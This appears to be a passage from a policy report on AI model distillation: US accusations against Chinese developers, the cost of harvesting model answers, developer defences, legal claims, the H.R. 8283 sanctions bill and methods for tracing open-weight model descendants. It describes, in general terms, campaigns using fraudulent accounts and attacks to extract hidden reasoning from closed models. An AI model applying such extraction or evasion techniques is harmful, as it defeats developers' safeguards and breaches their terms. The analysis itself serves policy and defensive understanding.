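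DeepSeek addressed the general accusation in a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of V3's initial training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Anyone who trains on recent web pages will have the same problem, which makes a resemblance between two models weaker evidence that one was deliberately trained on the other's outputs.

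Last summer, OpenAI found evidence of attempts to obtain protected reasoning. The activity began in early July, and on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, and was unsure whether all the activity was related. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation". This caution is appropriate because OpenAI saw attempts at extraction but did not see a student model being trained.

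### The dispute over Kimi K3

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a general accusation that China-based campaigns were using tens of thousands of accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He made it in a memo reported by ASIS International. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July, and on 22 July Kratsios accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several outside researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence.

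Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, credited the model's improvement to new architecture. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticised the release, acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Neither statement rules out a smaller contribution from another company's model.

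Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, objected that the dates made the accusation absurd. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that he gave 1 July as Fable's release date and 15 July as K3's, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record. Nobody could plausibly have done all of K3's training in that time. But distillation usually comes late in training, and Anthropic had seen MiniMax redirect its requests to a new model within a day. Moonshot may also have had access to Fable before 1 July, since Lawfare reported in October that the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and that they returned on 1 July. Fable is therefore unlikely to have had a central role in K3's training, but Moonshot could have used its outputs late in the process.

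### The September advisory

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made a much broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

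The advisory gives more detail than Kratsios did, listing the teacher models, the student model and the skills involved for several companies. It states that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable to train K3, and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of Step 4. But the agencies published no traffic records, training files or model comparisons that would let outsiders check these statements. They may have withheld such evidence to protect their sources.

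The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have used the whole list to train the original R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek released later versions of both R1 and V3, and the list may combine several versions under one name. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Training on its output may not be an offence, and if it is, it is a different one from using fraudulent accounts to reach Claude.

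The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work goes furthest beyond the published evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Large campaigns are good evidence that the companies valued the answers, but not that their models would have been much worse without them. Establishing that would require training similar models with and without the answers, or obtaining the companies' own tests.

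eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* points out that Anthropic had already documented activity by three of the six companies. This lends the advisory some support, though it may not be independent support if the agencies relied on information from Anthropic.

### What Chinese researchers published

The clearest evidence of training on other models' outputs comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's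 Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

These papers link specific student models to the teacher models whose outputs they were trained on. Developers cannot establish those links from their traffic records. But the projects described are small and use fairly old teacher models, and the papers do not show how anyone built K3 or Step 4. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but it does not tell companies to distil American models.

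*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used answers from American models to train small, specialised systems that run on local computers. Projects like these may matter more than the large campaigns to anyone trying to contain a capability, because they need far fewer answers and the resulting model has to do only one job.

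A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second account fits the experiments better, because student models gained most where they were already strong, and developers still had to build those models.

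China's foreign ministry has rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In July the commerce ministry had argued that Chinese models came out at about the same time as leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). A developer would have had difficulty copying a model released at the same time as its own, but could still have copied an earlier one. In a September statement carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies disclose in their own reports that they distil Chinese models.

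The ministry is right that distillation is common and that American companies also learn from Chinese models. But many of those models are open-weight, and their licences often allow distillation. The Americans object mainly to fraudulent accounts and breaches of terms of service. The ministry responded by objecting to the terms themselves, including their broad regional restrictions. When US officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitment.

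### What 16 million answers would cost

The three campaigns in Anthropic's February report involved about 16 million answers. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and the price was $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000 in total.

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 × $15 = $480,000

At the same rate, the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic reported would have cost $4,500. The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out distilled data, but adding $4,500 would barely change that figure. If DeepSeek trained on these exchanges, it avoided paying a share of the cost of developing Claude.

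The estimate of $480,000 omits several expenses:

- the tokens in the prompts, which can be long when they include documents or computer code
- hidden reasoning, which customers often pay for without seeing (an extra 8,000 tokens for each answer at the same price would raise the total to $2.4 million)
- wrong, repeated or useless answers that the developer discards
- the accounts themselves, and replacements for those the teacher's owner closes
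- staff to write prompts, check answers and run experiments
- the computing power to train the student
- the base model, which is likely to be the largest expense unless the developer starts from an open-weight one.

Discounts and flat-rate subscriptions could reduce the bill, and grading may need much shorter replies. A well-funded company could afford several times this amount anyway. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the answer to one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it repeatedly. Raising the price per token would therefore burden ordinary customers, who pay for every new answer, at least as much as a company that distils.

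### Developers' defences and their costs

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers or those of a cloud partner, so the developer can refuse it. Monsanto never had this kind of control over a soybean field. However, it is difficult for developers to recognise which requests to refuse.

Companies monitor usage for unusual volume, repetition and coordination. Individual accounts may not stand out. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the users OpenAI identified on 24 and 25 July averaged four prompts each. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and share warning signs with other companies.

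OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose considerably over the summer. These figures show that monitoring finds many suspicious accounts, but not what share of the total it finds. A rising count could mean better detection, more campaigns or both. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation, but the larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba shows that someone could still collect tens of millions of answers before losing access.

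Identity checks make it harder to replace a closed account. Anthropic has tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes, because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks also burden honest applicants, particularly those who lack the expected documents or need access quickly. Regional restrictions go further and exclude customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

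The best figures on any defence come from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. It compares GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in tests of hidden reasoning. Automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against the older model and 0.2% against the newer one. For reasoning produced in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

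Those are large improvements, although OpenAI chose the attacks itself and outsiders may find others. How much protection they give depends on what someone wants to copy. At a success rate of 0.2%, 16 million attempts would still yield 32,000 pieces of reasoning, compared with 8.6 million at the old rate. OpenAI would probably close the accounts long before that. But the s1 experiment needed far fewer than 32,000 examples, so a very low success rate protects a narrow skill only if monitoring also limits the number of attempts. Even when the reasoning is hidden, people can still train models on final answers and grades.

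Honest customers also lose something when developers hide a model's reasoning, and unlike buyers of hybrid maize, they get nothing extra in return. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) complains that customers pay for reasoning they cannot read and need it to trace what an autonomous system has done. He concedes that a chain of thought is not always reliable, but argues that it often shows the first sign of a process going wrong. A customer who cannot see it may notice the problem only after the system has deleted something important.

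The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Anthropic is developing measures with a similar aim and does not want them to affect legitimate customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one such method, which changes how a teacher model selects its words so that student models learn less from them. Stronger protection also made the teacher's answers less accurate.

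The harm that altered answers would do to honest users depends on how accurately a developer can identify distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillation campaigns. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would flag 22,500 distillation accounts and about 49,900 honest ones. More than two-thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would therefore belong to honest users. They may use subtly worse code without noticing, whereas a customer whose account is closed knows about it and can appeal.

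## Laws and sanctions against unauthorised distillation

A developer can close a suspicious account, but by then the customer may already have the answers it wanted. Only a court or a government can stop a student model that already exists. Lawyers have mostly had to base their arguments about distillation on older disputes over software, databases and websites.

Suppose a company abroad uses false names to open 1,000 accounts with an American developer. It accepts terms that forbid using the answers to train a competing model, pays the usual price for a million answers, and trains its own model on them. Lee argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how a company gained access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access. Both factors count against this company, but the developer might still win very little if it sued.

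### Five claims on the same facts

The company has plainly broken a contract, but the developer has to prove who agreed to it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that intermediaries and accounts spread across several countries make this difficult. The developer must also quantify its loss and show that the company trained on the answers, even though it cannot see the computers used for the training. The company paid for the answers, so the loss is mainly the business that the student model took away, which depends on how much the student learned from them. Setting large damages in the contract might not help, since the Federal Circuit refused to enforce Monsanto's clause setting damages at 120 times its licence fee.

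Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but they can also order someone to stop doing something if money would not be enough. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* (Hulse, Newby and colleagues) leaves open whether a court would ban the use of the student model.

Copyright binds people who never agreed to a contract, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. But American copyright requires a human author, and in January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a person who only writes prompts generally does not contribute enough to qualify as an author. Many of the million answers may therefore have no copyright owner. If a customer's writing appears in an answer, the customer has a better claim to that part than the developer. Developers' terms have also commonly given customers any rights the developer holds in the answers, though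 sometimes only if the customer obeys the terms.

Alternatively, it is hard to argue that the student model is itself a copy of the teacher when the two have different designs and parameters, because copyright protects expression and not the way something works. Monash Lens compares a model's style of reasoning to the menu structure in *Lotus v. Borland*, which a court treated as a method of operation that copyright does not protect. The developer's heavy spending on training does not help either, since the US Supreme Court has held that hard work alone does not create a copyright.

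Trade secret law protects the teacher's parameters and training methods, which the developer hides. Its protection is much less clear for abilities that anyone can observe by buying answers. The developer would have to show that the company acquired something secret by improper means. The federal statute treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as improper, and the company in this example arguably did both. The claim would be stronger if the company had used deceptive prompts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, as OpenAI says people tried to do in July. A developer that won could get damages and a court order against further use of the secret.

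The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply to a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database and had only misused what he found. The position of a company that trains on a model's answers in breach of the developer's terms looks similar. To use the Act, the developer would need to show that it had restricted access and that the company got past the restriction, for instance by using false identities to defeat a block on customers in China. A court could then award compensation and forbid further access, but the developer can already close the accounts.

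Hulse and colleagues are most hopeful about patents. A developer that invents a new kind of teacher model could patent the process of generating answers with it and training a student on them, or claim the student as the product of that process. Like Monsanto's patents, such a patent would bind people who had signed no agreement. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which courts granted permanent injunctions in about four-fifths of the cases between competitors in which they found infringement. However, developers have no test for identifying a student's teacher that is as reliable as Monsanto's test for its gene in a bean. Hulse and colleagues suggest that watermarks in the answers might one day provide such a test.

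A patent also requires the developer to publish how its invention works, and a US patent does not cover training in China.

| Claim | Hardest thing to prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Who accepted the terms, and what loss the training caused | Damages, occasionally an injunction |
| Copyright | That the developer owns a protected work | Damages, an injunction, destruction of copies |
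| Trade secret | That the company took something secret by improper means | Damages, an order against using the secret |
| Computer misuse | That the access, and not just the later use, was unauthorised | Compensation, an order against further access |
| Patent | That the student came from the patented process | Damages, an injunction |

Breach of contract is the best of these claims if the developer can identify the company that distilled its model and reach that company's assets. Trade secret law could become more useful as developers hide more of their models' reasoning, because a rival would have to bypass a safeguard to obtain that reasoning.

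Neither Hulse and colleagues nor Monash Lens cites a lawsuit over distillation itself, though they may have missed one, or one may have been filed since they wrote.

### People who only download the answers

The company in the example might publish its million answers, and a university laboratory in another country might download them to train a model. The laboratory never had an account or accepted the developer's terms, so the contract claim fails. Its position is similar to that of a company that receives cells from a scientist without signing the UBMTA. The computer misuse claim also fails, because the laboratory has not used the developer's computers.

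Copyright is unlikely to help if the answers have no human author. Trade secret law can apply to someone who knew, or should have known, that another person obtained a secret improperly, but information stops being secret once it is widely published. The developer's remaining option is a patent, if it has one that covers the laboratory's training process in the laboratory's own country. A laboratory in this position may well have no legal duty to the developer.

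Even when both parties to a data licence are known, it can be unclear whether one of them has breached it. Fastcase, which runs a legal research database, licensed its data in 2021 to Alexi, a company that used AI and human lawyers to write legal memos. The licence allowed use for "internal research purposes" and ruled out commercial or competing uses. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase alleges that Alexi later trained and ran a public generative AI product on the data. Alexi denies any breach and says the licence was never meant to exclude such a product.

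Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and misuse of its brand. Alexi asked the court to restore its access while the case continued. On 18 December 2025 the judge refused, finding the harm Alexi described "too speculative" for emergency relief. The judge did not decide whether training on the data broke the licence.

Much of Fastcase's database consists of court decisions that anyone may copy, so the company relies heavily on its contract to protect it. AI developers are in a similar position because their models' answers may belong to nobody. Fastcase's licence predates ChatGPT and does not mention generative AI. Terms that expressly forbid training a competing model are clearer, but Fastcase has the advantage of knowing who signed its licence.

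### What Congress would punish

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026. The bill would have the government identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American closed models. It would not give developers a new right to sue.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

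1. It gets around technical, contractual or geographic limits on access, or around identity checks.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's output to train or improve another model.

The company with 1,000 false accounts meets all three. A small firm in Berlin that opens one account in its own name and breaks the terms by training a chatbot on 500 answers meets the third. The definition has no minimum number of queries. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not just Chinese or Russian companies. An American firm that did the same would not be covered. The university laboratory would probably not be covered either, because the definition depends on querying the model and the laboratory only downloaded a file.

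The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, structure, coordination and timing, their concentration on particular capabilities, the use of several accounts together, and any correlation with the development of another model. Anthropic relies on much the same evidence in its published case against MiniMax. Under the bill, the government would not have to prove that anyone had trained a student model on the answers, which is the hardest part of a private lawsuit.

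The same signs can appear in honest work. A team testing how well a model answers chemistry questions might send 20,000 similar prompts from several accounts, and a rival might happen to release a model the following month. The team would still need to have broken an access rule or a ban on training, but breaching a minor contractual limit might be enough once officials had inferred a bad purpose.

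Training that complies with the developer's terms, or that the developer expressly permits, does not count as an attack, so a developer could change what counts as an attack by changing its terms. The bill has a separate exception for sellers of accounts. A company would not be a "fraudulent account network provider" just because it provides a service that disguises users' locations to help people in restricted countries use the internet freely.

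### A public list and optional sanctions

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to assess which companies had carried out attacks and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. They would send Congress a report 30 days later and update it annually for three years. They would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year, which could stay online for up to five years. Officials could not reveal a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so the public might see a company's name but not the evidence against it. The introduced bill has no procedure for contesting an entry.

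Companies on that list would not automatically be penalised. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A listing could also cover affiliates in which a company owns at least a half share. Under the bill as introduced, the vote would cover only attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. The committee would have to vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if officials took the full 180 days for the assessment, the first vote would cover about a month of conduct.

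The bill would let the president go further and block all of a company's property and transactions under US jurisdiction, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. It exempts humanitarian trade and authorised intelligence work. Unlike the Entity List vote, this power would also apply to companies in the first assessment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April. The introduced text made the State Department responsible for the first assessment and the public list. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, reports that the committee adopted a technical amendment by Huizenga that replaced the State Department with the Commerce Department almost throughout. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring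 American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the amended version would cost $35 million through 2031.

Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga proposed this in June, in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) urged Congress to impose penalties that would make distillation attacks "cost more than they yield". On the Senate side, a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named three AI chip bills likely to be included, but not this one.

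The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A text of the defence bill dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, none named after H.R. 8283. Parts of the proposal could still appear in the defence bill, for instance in the division called "Other Matters". Otherwise, both chambers must pass it separately before this Congress ends in early January, or it will lapse.

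### The White House memorandum and the NIST bill

In a 23 April memo, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios accused China-based campaigns of extracting American capabilities. The memo commits the administration to telling American developers who is attacking them and how, helping them coordinate, and working with them on best practices. The administration also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposes none.

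IAPS wanted the memo to state which legal powers the government would use, and to consider whether distillers were getting advanced American chips or renting them abroad. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more favourable to the memo. It cites reports that on 24 April the State Department told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

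A more modest proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. The bill, by Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop. A definition written by technical staff might be easier to revise than one in a sanctions law, and smaller developers could use the guidance without building their own detection methods.

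Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5% to 10% as much. That would be a tenfold to twentyfold saving. Epoch AI thinks the saving in computing power needed to approach the frontier is probably smaller.

No company appears to have been added to the Entity List for distillation. Hansen was still calling for such sanctions in November. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI, in January 2025, but said it did so because the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. In their September advisory, the three US agencies named Z.AI among the companies running distillation campaigns.

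### Sharing warnings between competitors

When one developer closes a network of fraudulent accounts, the people behind it can try another developer the same day. Sharing payment details, network addresses and typical prompts would help the second developer recognise them. But the developers are competitors, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. They could break the law if they discussed prices along with threats, or agreed to cut off a customer that both wanted to keep out of the market.

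Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. In April, Bloomberg reported that their sharing of information about distillation was still limited because they were unsure what the law allowed. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will slow it down as long as each exchange needs its own legal analysis.

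In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress enacted a similar protection the following year. A Just Security article recommends the same protection for sharing information about distillation, starting with a statement from the two agencies because they could issue it quickly. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the agencies for one.

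In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a law of this kind. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes an "affirmative defense" for developers that work together in good faith only to address certain AI security risks, including distillation. A developer could still be sued, and would then have to show that its conduct qualified.

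The bill would let companies share warnings about suspicious accounts and also agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, provided they gave written notice first (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Such an agreement deserves closer scrutiny because it could hurt customers and smaller rivals much more than sharing network addresses would. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but that it no longer seemed certain to stay there.

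Antitrust relief for sharing warnings seems worthwhile whatever happens to the sanctions. It does little harm to honest customers unless one developer's mistake about a customer spreads to every other company. Any shared system should therefore give people a way to correct false reports.

### Objections to the bill

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but objects to basing federal sanctions on breaches of private terms of service. Those terms differ between companies, change often, and can prohibit conduct that poses no security threat. The bill's third condition partly meets this objection because it applies only to terms that specifically forbid training on a model's output, but it still lets a private company decide what the government may punish.

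Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems right, because it would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported but not the Berlin firm. It would mainly miss large foreign companies that distil a model openly under their own names, though in those cases the developer at least knows whom to sue.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. H.R. 8283 reduces this risk by covering only foreign persons and closed models and by exempting authorised work, but a researcher abroad would still need a company's permission to test its closed model for faults. Maldonado therefore recommends explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

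She also objects to a public list based largely on what American AI companies tell the government. A wrongly listed company could lose customers without ever seeing the evidence. Just Security replies that the bill would make more of the record public than ordinary sanctions do, because officials would have to report to Congress on each company's methods. Both points are sound. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing, which would not require officials to reveal secret sources. September's advisory shows why this matters, since some of the dates in its list for DeepSeek do not fit.

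The companies asking for protection have themselves trained on other people's work. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and writers are suing American developers for using their work without permission or payment. A developer that defends learning from a copyrighted novel as lawful will find it awkward to call learning from a chatbot's uncopyrighted answer theft. It can still object to distillers using false identities and evading restrictions, which has little to do with who owns the text. But the bill's third condition does not require deception, so Maldonado's narrower definition would also better answer the charge of inconsistency. Her version would not remove the bill's other double standard, which is that it protects only American owners and punishes only foreign distillers.

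Industry groups have also complained about the burden on cloud companies. If the Commerce Department listed a large Chinese developer, American cloud and model-hosting companies would have to check which of their customers were its affiliates. Blocking sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting, and leave American firms unsure whether they could keep using products built on that developer's open-weight models. Just Security suggests reducing the disruption with general licences and time to wind down existing contracts. These measures would help customers, but each exception would let the sanctioned company keep some of its business.

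### Whether sanctions would change behaviour abroad

If distillation saves a company $50 million in research and its managers expect a 10% chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost more than $500 million for the expected loss to exceed the savings. Alibaba, which trades around the world and has shares listed in New York, could easily lose that much from blocking sanctions. A start-up with few foreign customers might not, particularly if it already gets its chips through intermediaries.

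Sanctions also work better if companies can escape them by stopping. Just Security argues that optional sanctions give the president more leverage than mandatory ones, because he can withhold them if a company ends its distillation campaigns and offers verifiable commitments. But companies may expect him to trade the sanctions away in talks with Beijing, which would weaken the threat. Commitments would also be hard to verify, because a company could keep buying a model's answers through intermediaries after promising to stop.

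Zhipu's addition to the Entity List in 2025 is weak evidence about whether listing deters distillation. If September's advisory is right, the listing did not keep the company away from American models. But the government had listed Zhipu for a different reason, so the company had no particular incentive to give up distillation. Listing a company expressly for distillation, with a clear way off the list, would be a fairer test.

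Officials could also target the sellers of fraudulent accounts, many of whom operate outside China and may depend on banks and cloud providers in countries friendly to the United States. Sellers have less to gain from a campaign than the developers they supply, so smaller penalties might deter them. New sellers could replace those who quit, but higher prices and frequent interruptions would still hurt a campaign that needs millions of answers. They probably wouldn't hurt one that needs only a thousand.

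Sanctions could mainly help by giving American developers and others more time. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security. He speaks for the companies that want protection, and his estimate doesn't separate distillation from other causes. If sanctions restored even a month or two, American developers could earn more before rivals caught up, and the people responsible for vulnerable software would have longer to fix it.

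Sanctions against named companies would not stop others from using what those companies had already released. According to a study of the Chinese AI industry cited by Just Security, a few laboratories extract capabilities and the rest adopt them through published methods and open-weight models. Sanctions may reduce a company's income, but if it has already put its student model online, anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it and training new models from it.

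## Tracing the descendants of open-weight models

A developer that sells access to a closed model can count the requests it receives and close suspicious accounts. Once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, it can do neither, because anyone can download the file and run it privately. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, merge it with another by combining the two models' parameters, distil it into a smaller model, or rename it, all without the developer seeing.

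Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. People who upload a model don't have to name the one it came from, and nobody checks the information they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no parent model listed.

### Chinese models inside American products

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered the models' origin, training and possible distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

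Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi but disclosed this only after releasing the model, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported that the public found out because an independent developer identified the underlying model.

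Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company paid a Chinese developer or needed one to run the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

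The investigation is good evidence that a company can build on a Chinese model without its customers knowing, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of them had broken the law. The chairs put Chinese models at 41% of a year's downloads from the leading sharing site, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one copy may serve millions of customers while another may never run. The chairs cite September's advisory from the three US security agencies for their claim that Chinese developers distilled American models, so they add little independent evidence for it.

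### Comparing parameters

Two models trained separately start from different random parameters and stay different, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly. An investigator with both files can therefore line up the parameters, *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² × Σ b_i²)

The result is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates it by sampling the same positions in every model, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte file. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

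The tool combines this score with three other measures. In a test on 13 public models whose developers had documented their origins, it named the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. But if those comparisons were independent, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence), or up to 280 false matches among 10,000 unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a more rigorous method, which gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models had been trained independently. The method identified every related pair among 210 pairs of models.

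Parameters can even reveal the recipe of a merged model. If *y* is the merged model's sampled parameters and each *x_i* is a parent's, then

y ≈ Σ α_i x_i, where Σ α_i = 1

The parents of a merged model usually come from the same base model, so their parameters are almost identical, and an ordinary calculation cannot separate their contributions. Because the parents' shares add up to 1, investigators can subtract one parent from the merged model and from the other parents, then compare only the changes made by fine-tuning. For Monarch-7B, this method gave shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its creator had published. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar.

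These methods have already been used in a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a layer-by-layer measure of Huawei's Pangu Pro model had a correlation of 0.927 with the same measure of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Correlations between unrelated models are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

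A direct comparison can fail if someone adds or removes layers, or deliberately rearranges the parameters in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. *Independence Tests* proposes a second method that still works after such rearrangement but does not give exact p-values. Like a DNA profile of cells, a parameter match shows descent but not whether the owner allowed it.

Comparing parameters cannot reveal distillation, because the student model has its own parameters. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found that their test cleanly separated fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants from distilled students, which looked like unrelated models.

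### Recognising a model from its behaviour

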